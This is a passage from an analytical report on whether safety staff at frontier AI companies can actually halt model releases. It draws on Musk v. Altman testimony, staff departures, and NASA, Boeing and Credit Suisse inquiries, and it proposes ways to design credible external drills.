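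OpenAI's directors learned of "the breach" in India by chance, when an employee asked Tasha McCauley, as she was leaving a board meeting, whether she knew about it. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the incident was "just kind of completely ignored".

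Altman may not have been hiding anything. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless more junior staff gave the advice. Either Altman knew and withheld a serious breach from the board, or the news had not reached him even though some of his employees knew.

A second dispute concerned GPT-4 itself. According to a March 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three contentious additions to the model. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one. Any director can make the same check with very little effort by asking to see the signed approval before a launch.

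Microsoft's 2023 statement did not mention the test in India. Its claim that GPT-4 had gone through the review was presumably true of the version released publicly in March 2023, but anyone relying on the statement would have assumed that nobody had skipped the review.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The next dispute came in 2023, over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. In recorded testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

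Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a harsher version at the trial. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that he accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that this was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was asked to assume the accusation was true, his answer doesn't help establish what Altman did.

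If Murati did send the model to the board, the review took place, and Molo was wrong about the point that matters most for the power to halt a deployment. The dispute may also have begun as an honest disagreement. It may be unclear whether a faster version of a model that the board has already reviewed needs another review, and executives can misremember legal advice. Murati could testify that Altman's statement was false, but she could not testify to whether he believed it when he made it.

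The review seems to have gone ahead because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive told her and knew whom to ask. A junior tester might have believed him. A company could reduce this risk by accepting an exemption only when the lawyer who granted it puts it in writing and copies the reviewers.

### What witnesses said in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. Four former OpenAI employees and board members testified about how it handled safety, some in recorded depositions.

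Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and that it told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team. Team members could look for other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted. Her complaint is that safety work lost support. It is stronger than her departure note, which said she was "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. The two accounts are compatible, and people often write more gently to colleagues than they speak in court.

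McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed resistance to oversight and lies among their concerns. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of deceit and said Altman had manipulated the board's processes. She added that concerns raised by Murati and by the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had significantly advanced the board's own concerns.

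This testimony is more about what the directors could find out than about overruled objections. Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her, so it would be a stretch to present her as a safety officer whose objection he rejected.

In its defence, OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, which also reported Murati's recollection of Musk "creating chaos" among executives. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported Altman's testimony that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide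 meeting*, reported that several witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. One of them, the company's "chief futurist", said Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety.

Opposing lawyers also questioned the witnesses' expertise and interests. Schizer charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000. A lawyer for Microsoft, which Musk was also suing, pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need that knowledge to judge a board's responsibilities.

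The court never decided whose account was right. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The lawyers therefore had little reason to investigate who had objected to each OpenAI release.

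Testimony still has advantages over a resignation essay. Witnesses can face prosecution for lying, the other side can question them, and a court can compel unwilling people to testify. The public learned of the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested because Zico Kolter had to testify in the same case.

### The cases sorted by complaint

| Person and company | What they described | Kind of complaint | Reply from the company or its staff |
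|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Too little computing power; products put ahead of safety | Starved safety work | Altman agreed that there was more to do; OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | A company unready for AGI; pressure on publishing | Wrong strategy | OpenAI did not comment to Fortune |
| Kokotajlo on the India test, 2022 | Microsoft tested GPT-4 without the DSB's approval | Close to an overruled objection | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it |
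| Mira Murati on GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman wrongly told her that lawyers had exempted the model from review | Attempt to skip a review, apparently unsuccessful | Altman testified that he is honest and trustworthy |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI dissolved her team and turned towards products | Starved safety work | OpenAI let team members look for other jobs in the company |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | A race to build superintelligence | Wrong strategy | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger |
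| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Launches too close together to allow enough care | Starved safety work and wrong strategy | OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices |

None of these people has publicly described asking OpenAI's or Anthropic's leadership to halt a release and being refused. That should slightly raise confidence that safety staff at the two companies can veto a release, but former employees have strong reasons not to disclose such a refusal.

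### Ordinary turnover, contracts and shares

If each person in a safety team of 30 has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year for ordinary reasons, there is a 96% chance that at least one will leave that year. A single departure therefore provides almost no evidence, even if it comes at a suggestive moment. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack, but the timing alone does not connect the two events.

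A wave of departures is harder to attribute to ordinary turnover than a single resignation. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 people to 16 within months. At an ordinary turnover rate of 10% a year, about three would have left in a year. But rivals were also hiring, and Leike, who had criticised OpenAI, joined one of them, Anthropic, which gave him a better-supported team.

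Contracts can also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual.

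Anthropic had also included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Shares can encourage silence even when no contract clause requires it. Someone who holds $10 million in a company's stock would lose $1 million if a damaging story cut the price by 10%. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, which is good evidence that he meant what he said about the dangers of superintelligence, but not that he knew anything about an override.

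Staff who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs. In autumn 2026, Bot Mutiny noted reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Any company may protect its secrets, and the dismissals had no reported link to Robinson's resignation. But colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did may become more cautious about what they disclose.

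Public support for a chief executive can be equally misleading. Before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Murati had given Sutskever material about Altman's conduct. Within days of the dismissal, she was the first to sign a letter in which employees threatened to quit unless the board gave way. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her concerns had influenced the directors. Anyone counting signatures would have recorded one of the board's main sources as an opponent of its decision.

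Some employees who stay do speak out, though. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct" about the danger, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic's employees can evidently say alarming things about AI in general, but revealing that a named executive ignored a warning about a product now on sale takes more courage.

All this makes silence weaker evidence. In the earlier example, an observer who heard no account of an overruled objection should move from 50% to 58%. If contracts, shares and fear suppress two-thirds of such accounts, the figure should rise only to 52%.

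### Should safety staff leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). He argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he had once played down the risks himself to keep doing work he loved, and asked researchers at the companies to consider whether they were doing the same.

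Bengio also founded and runs LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and his essay is partly a recruitment appeal. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but when he claims that people can do more good elsewhere, that includes his own organisation.

He accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", especially the access to information and resources that employees have. That access is hard to replace when the aim is to halt a release. Suppose ten people review a model and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing a certain danger. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 89%. If five leave and nobody replaces them, that chance falls to 67%, regardless of who has formal authority to stop the release.

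Departures also change who is left. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes those most likely to complain. If the most worried safety staff follow Bengio's advice, the company will probably receive and override fewer objections, and its record will look better.

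Employees can have more influence by threatening to leave than by leaving. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI executives once discussed getting rival governments to compete to fund the company, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, said the risk of losing staff always seemed to carry more weight with Altman than the danger of the plan. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said he wasn't serious about the idea. In the November 2023 crisis, the board reversed a decision because of the threat of a mass departure.

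Safety staff have less leverage than the whole workforce had in 2023, and some executives might be glad to see persistent objectors leave. Staff would have more leverage if they agreed beforehand on what would make them resign together, such as the release of a model despite a written objection from the head of testing, and told the chief executive about the agreement in advance. If they resign one by one for different reasons, fewer people remain who can threaten to leave, and the resignations don't put pressure on any particular decision.

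Staying helps only if people keep objecting. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and decided to "put their head down". Someone who thinks this way may do excellent technical work but adds little to the company's ability to stop a release.

The case for staying is therefore strongest for employees who test models before release or help decide whether to release them, and who are still willing to object. It is much weaker for those whose work mainly makes the next model easier to ship. Some people can leave and still keep some influence over releases. Benton's new employer, METR, already examines models inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff can question a release there without risking a promotion or their shares. But they depend on the companies for access, and neither company has given METR a veto.

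## Safety staff who were overruled at NASA, Boeing and Credit Suisse

Former employees of AI companies can mostly choose what to disclose, but after a fatal accident or a multibillion-dollar loss, investigators can question the people involved and read what they wrote at the time. The inquiries into NASA, Boeing and Credit Suisse therefore explain how safety objections fail in much more detail than former AI employees' accounts do. They also record what formal authority the objectors had and what an outsider could have noticed beforehand.

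### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed each booster's joints and let hot gas escape. The rings had never flown colder than 53°F (12°C), and forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F.

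This was close to a veto, because Thiokol had to certify that the boosters were ready. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision themselves, and Thiokol recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

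Lund explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove the boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, because five of the joints held even on the flight that killed the whole crew. A prediction that every joint would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

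The managers had some reasonable arguments, but these only showed that the evidence was unclear, which would have counted against launching in a normal flight review. Soot had also leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold could not explain all the damage, and the engineers admitted they couldn't quantify the risk. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

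When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall did not tell the shuttle programme's senior managers about the dispute. Four top officials, including the launch director, testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had. An outsider counting overrides by top officials would therefore have found none here.

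NASA's safety staff were supposed to act as a watchdog, but nobody thought to invite them to the call. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that safety offices at two NASA centres answered to the managers whose work they checked. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

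NASA also had a formal way to stop launches, called a launch constraint. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985, after engineers found that a ring had probably failed to seal in flight. He could also waive it, and did so six times in a row. NASA's rules required his office to report the constraint to the programme's senior managers, but it didn't. An outsider could have discovered the reporting lines and staff cuts from organisation charts and budgets, but would have needed NASA's internal files to find the waivers.

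### Columbia and the missing images

The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office under an associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the new official never received direct authority, and that safety work still depended on other NASA programmes and centres for funding.

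In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to assess the damage. The accident investigation board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to an extract published by Spaceflight Now. Managers had decided early on that the strike was a maintenance problem and wanted engineers to justify the request, which they could not do without the images. A government mapping agency had offered to take images, but bureaucracy kept NASA from accepting, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress. Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Furniss reported that nobody knows whether images would have saved the crew.

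NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". The engineers were asking only for information, not for a halt, and they couldn't get it.

This time an outsider could have found good evidence in advance. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. A review in 1999 found that managers were using past success to justify greater risk. In 2002 a task force warned that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, which would let it stop any launch. Columbia took off before NASA had adopted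 the idea. However, NASA's outside safety panel had concluded in 1996 that handing shuttle operations to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks.

### An authority over waivers

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Rear Admiral Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and have the sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. NASA has noted that the board stressed the authority should have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

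If such an authority had existed in 1985, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. The power to define an anomaly would also have mattered, because Marshall did not class O-ring damage as an anomaly and so left it out of the reports that informed senior managers of such problems. An AI company can hide a problem in the same way by deciding that a worrying test result isn't a safety result.

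The board modelled its proposal on organisations with better records. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders encourage minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, managers must critically examine the decision themselves. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, has no schedule or budget to protect. The board credited it with helping to keep the failure rate of those rockets to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Differences between the rockets may explain some of that gap.

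### STS-121: a launch over written objections

In June 2006 NASA was preparing Discovery for mission STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. Engineers worried about foam on the ice-frost ramps of the shuttle's tank, which insulated metal fittings. They rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected the foam to cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. NASA planned about 17 more flights. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a system officially in that category.

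Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, refused to approve the launch of STS-121. They handwrote "no-go" on the flight certificate, but added that they would not contest the decision, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. NASA (2006) quoted a joint statement in which both men said they wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that several NASA centres had also registered objections.

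Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard the arguments at the review and formally accepted the risk. He said the danger was to the vehicle and the programme, not the crew, and that NASA had to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

O'Connor and Scolese could not veto Griffin's decision, but they could make sure that he made it himself. O'Connor said this was one reason for his vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Thiokol's engineers had a stronger position in 1986, because Hardy would not launch against the company's advice, but the people with the final say never heard from them.

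An open override has other advantages over a suppressed objection. Griffin was publicly responsible for the decision, so he would have had to answer for an accident. He also had to give a reason, which others could check. For example, reporters asked how NASA could launch a rescue shuttle that had the same ramps, and O'Connor agreed that it would be a tough call. NASA released the review documents before the flight, so outsiders could read the objections in time to contest the decision.

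Griffin still overrode the objectors, which became easier when they announced that they would not appeal. The safe landing doesn't show that he was right, because a flight with a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the shuttle would still end safely 98% of the time.

An AI company could easily copy the certificate. The head of safety would write "go" or "no-go" with reasons, and a chief executive who wanted to proceed would sign below to accept the risk. This would make it much harder to overrule the head of safety quietly, though it would not give them a veto.

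### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US government's aviation regulator, lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Certifying engineers can refuse to approve a design that breaks the rules. This gives them more formal authority than most AI safety staff have, but Boeing pays and promotes them.

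In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of the certifying employees who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The survey gave Boeing, but not outsiders, a warning about its certifiers' independence two years before the first crash. It doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, or that pressure caused the crashes.

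After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review by an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. The panel published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. By then Boeing had moved the management of its certifying staff away from the design engineers and business units. The panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for interference, but found that managers could still retaliate against these staff through pay and furlough rankings. Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's certifying work. Some engineers had new supervisors "on paper" but still reported to their old ones.

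The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its reforms were working, and Boeing supplied none. Many employees distrusted the anonymity of the company's reporting system and preferred to raise concerns with their managers, who did not always record them. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the certifiers and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

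The panel relied mostly on interviews, so it couldn't say how common these problems were, and Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents. Still, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Some warning signs had been public for years. When the FAA asked companies in 2009 about requiring formal safety management systems, Boeing replied that it expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, it promised to adopt such a system, but the FAA did not accept the one for Boeing's commercial aircraft until 2020, after both crashes. Outsiders can also check pay. The panel calculated from a public filing that product safety made up only about 4% of the company's annual incentive award for 2022.

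Like Boeing's certifiers, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judge their own employers' products.

### Credit Suisse's limits on Archegos

Risk staff at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse had numerical limits, which should be easier to enforce than an engineer's judgement. One client, Archegos Capital Management, invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune and used the bank's credit to bet heavily on a few companies' shares. Archegos collapsed in March 2021, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report that July.

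Credit Suisse had one risk team inside the business that served Archegos and a separate credit risk department outside it. The bank estimated how much it could lose if Archegos failed, and set a limit of $20 million on this potential exposure. By April 2020 the estimate was more than ten times the limit, and by August it was above $500 million. Staff saw the breaches but treated the measure as unreliable. They paid more attention to a second limit, based on a simulated market crash, which Archegos also exceeded.

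At Credit Suisse, breaching a risk limit did not trigger any action, so nobody had to overrule the risk staff. In early 2021 the bank asked Archegos to accept terms requiring more collateral. Archegos kept putting off the discussion, and in March the bank paid it $2.4 billion under the existing terms, days before Archegos collapsed.

Credit Suisse had little to gain from this patience. It earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, so the loss equaled more than 340 years of that income. So safety staff can lose an argument even when the client or product isn't especially profitable. The investigators found no fraud, but they concluded that nobody at the bank, including its senior risk officers, seemed to have fully understood the danger. A stronger veto might therefore have made no difference unless the limits had stopped new trades automatically.

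The public could not see these limits. Hwang's previous fund had publicly pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, which was a reason for caution about the client but not evidence about the bank's controls. An examiner with access to the bank could have found the problem in an afternoon by asking for a list of every limit, every breach and what followed each breach.

### Signs that recurred

| Sign | Where it appeared | What to ask an AI company |
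|---|---|---|
| People breach a limit and nothing happens | Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times; Archegos stayed far above its limit | When a model missed a pass mark, what did the company do? |
| Safety staff answer to the people they check | NASA's safety offices; Boeing's certifiers; the risk team inside Credit Suisse's business | Who sets the pay of the head of safety, and who can dismiss them? |
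| The objector has to prove the danger | Challenger; Columbia | If the evidence is unclear, does the release wait or go ahead? |
| The decision-maker never hears the objection | Challenger; Boeing's dealings with FAA managers | Who receives the objection in its original words? |

An outsider can usually find out who reports to whom without the company's help. Breaches of the rules are harder to find because companies keep records of them private, but they are better evidence, since they show what people did when a rule became inconvenient.

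A shift in the burden of proof is the hardest sign to spot. It can happen in a single conversation, and Lund said he didn't notice it until days later. The wording of a decision can reveal it. When OpenAI's incident responders advised before the Hugging Face attack that stopping the evaluation "was not required", they seem to have asked whether they had to stop, rather than the safer question of whether they had good reason to continue.

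### The danger of hindsight

Investigators start with a disaster and look for what led to it, so they can easily find warnings that meant little at the time. The commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the booster joints were hazardous. That judgment is much easier to make after an accident. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, observes that the commission's reading has dominated later discussion. Gehman also warned against a one-sided view of NASA, saying that a list of the good things the agency does would be thicker than his board's report, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

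The same signs also appear when nothing goes wrong. All six shuttle flights that Mulloy cleared by waiving the constraint returned safely. Foam hit shuttles for 22 years before it destroyed one. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline, which looks a little like relaxing a limit after breaching it, but apparently did no harm.

Suppose that 5 of 100 organisations will have a disaster in the next ten years, and that the signs are present in four of those five and in 30% of the other 95. About 32 or 33 organisations then show the signs, but only four of them will have a disaster. Seeing the signs should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a disaster from 5% to about 12%.

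The signs are more useful for judging whether safety staff can stop a release than for predicting disasters, because weak safety staff are probably much more common than disasters. Suppose safety staff lack a real veto at half of all companies, and the signs appear at 80% of those companies and 30% of the rest. Finding the signs at a company should then raise the probability that its safety staff lack a real veto from 50% to 73%. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The Columbia board compared NASA with organisations picked for their good safety records. It would also have needed organisations that resembled NASA but had no accident.

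The reviews of NASA from 1990, 1999 and 2002 don't have this problem, because they predate the loss of Columbia. Outsiders can do the same for AI companies by recording now which signs they see at each one, before they know which will have a serious accident.

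## How to make a test credible to outsiders

A company can run an honest drill, pass it and still fail to convince outsiders, because a company whose safety staff have no power could announce the same result. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained when such an announcement is informative. In his model, employers can't see how able a worker is, but able workers find it easier to get an education. A degree then identifies able workers, even if they learned nothing useful, provided that less able workers find it too hard to be worth getting. Similarly, passing a test is good evidence that safety staff can halt a deployment only if a company whose staff lack that power would find the test costly or hard to pass.

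To be credible to outsiders, a test has to cost more for companies whose safety staff lack a real veto than for companies whose staff have one. Suppose a reputation for having a real veto is worth $50 million a year to a company. If an announced drill costs every company $1 million, they will all take it and pass. Raising the cost to $20 million for everyone wouldn't help, because every company would still gain by paying.

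Suppose an outside examiner secretly plants one false finding a year, and the company receives four real findings that look just as serious. A company without a real veto can be sure of passing only if it halts for all five. If the planted finding costs $5 million in delay and each real one costs $20 million, halting for all five costs it $85 million, more than the reputation is worth. A company with a real veto would have halted for the four real findings anyway, so the test costs it only $5 million. A company could gamble by halting for some findings and ignoring others, so the penalty for failing has to be large enough to deter that.

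### Design choices that make a test hard to fake

The company should publish the pass mark in advance. Publishing the scenario would spoil the test, but the examiner can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing one word would change the string, so when the examiner releases the scenario afterwards, anyone can check that it is the original. The scenario document should include some random text, or staff could guess likely scenarios and check their hashes against the published one.

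The examiner should choose the time and the scenario, because a company would be tempted to pick a quiet week. The examiner should test only major releases, and only after the chief executive has signed the launch plan. The signature is evidence that the leadership wanted to proceed, which outsiders could not establish for GPT-6.1 Astra.

A sealed record of each seeded finding, held outside the company, protects outsiders as well as staff. Without it, a company that ignored a real warning could later claim the warning was only a drill.

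The examiner also needs to read the original messages and decision logs and to interview staff without a manager present. Otherwise the company could write a tidy account afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues, about safety testing in general, that many risks depend on a company's procedures and its response to worrying behaviour, which an outsider can't see by testing only the finished model. Apollo Research wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

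Publishing failures matters as much as any of these other measures. Say a hard test would be passed by 90% of companies with a real veto but only 20% of the others. An observer who sees one pass should then raise their estimate that the company has a real veto from 50% to 82%. But if a company can run five such tests in private and announce only a success, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one without a real veto. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the observer should raise their estimate only to 60%. The examiner should therefore register every test publicly before the period in which it may happen, and publish every result.

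Finally, failing the test needs a consequence that management cannot waive, such as holding the next major release until the company passes a second test. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could impose this consequence, since it can already require a halt. Anthropic's board could write it into the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the chief executive cannot amend alone. A company could also put the test in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, so that skipping the test would break the law.

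### How little a yearly drill can establish

If a company fails a fraction p of its drills, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent drills in a row. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n passes and no failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
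| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A company that holds one drill a year and passes every time would need 29 years to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 10% of the time. By then its leaders and staff would have changed, so the early results would in effect come from a different organisation. Quarterly drills would produce ten results in two and a half years. Ten passes would put the upper bound on the company's failure rate at 26%, and one failure among the ten would raise it to 39%.

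Companies could pool their results. If six companies each passed two drills in a year, the upper bound on their average failure rate would be 22%. One of the six could still fail much more often than average, because two passes only rule out a failure rate above 78%.

The formula treats all drills alike, however easy they are. If 90% of companies with a real veto and 80% of the others would pass an easy drill, ten passes in a row should raise an observer's confidence that a company's veto is real from 50% to 76%. Two passes in the hard test described above should raise it from 50% to 95%. A company that can run only one drill a year should therefore focus on making that drill difficult. Both calculations assume that the results are independent, which they won't be if the chief executive has learned to recognise a test.

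### Who could act as examiner

Most large companies have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to management. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should have one too. Internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. His *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) applies a model from other industries, in which operational staff manage risks, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both.

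Internal auditors could run tests cheaply and often because they already have access to the company's systems. But they are employees, like the Boeing engineers who certified Boeing's aircraft, and boards rarely publish internal audit reports. Internal auditors are better placed to help directors find failures in the escalation process than to convince the public that safety staff can halt a deployment.

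An outside audit firm is more independent, although the company usually pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it later reviews, or that agrees to leave major risks out of its scope. She recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start and state in their reports what they did not examine. Her firm sells such assessments, but the advice would also expose weak work in her industry.

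Anthropic already pays for some outside checking, but little of it concerns whether staff can halt a deployment. GovAI pointed out that version 3.0 of the company's policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now also request a review. GovAI also suggested that Anthropic require board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level, which would give an examiner a formal decision to test.

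Evaluators who work inside the company can see more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot block the six evaluators from publishing their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

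Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. It explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can follow deployment decisions and speak directly to employees, both of which are necessary for testing whether staff can halt a deployment. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, which is the kind of commercial relationship that Desai wants assessors to disclose.

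Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

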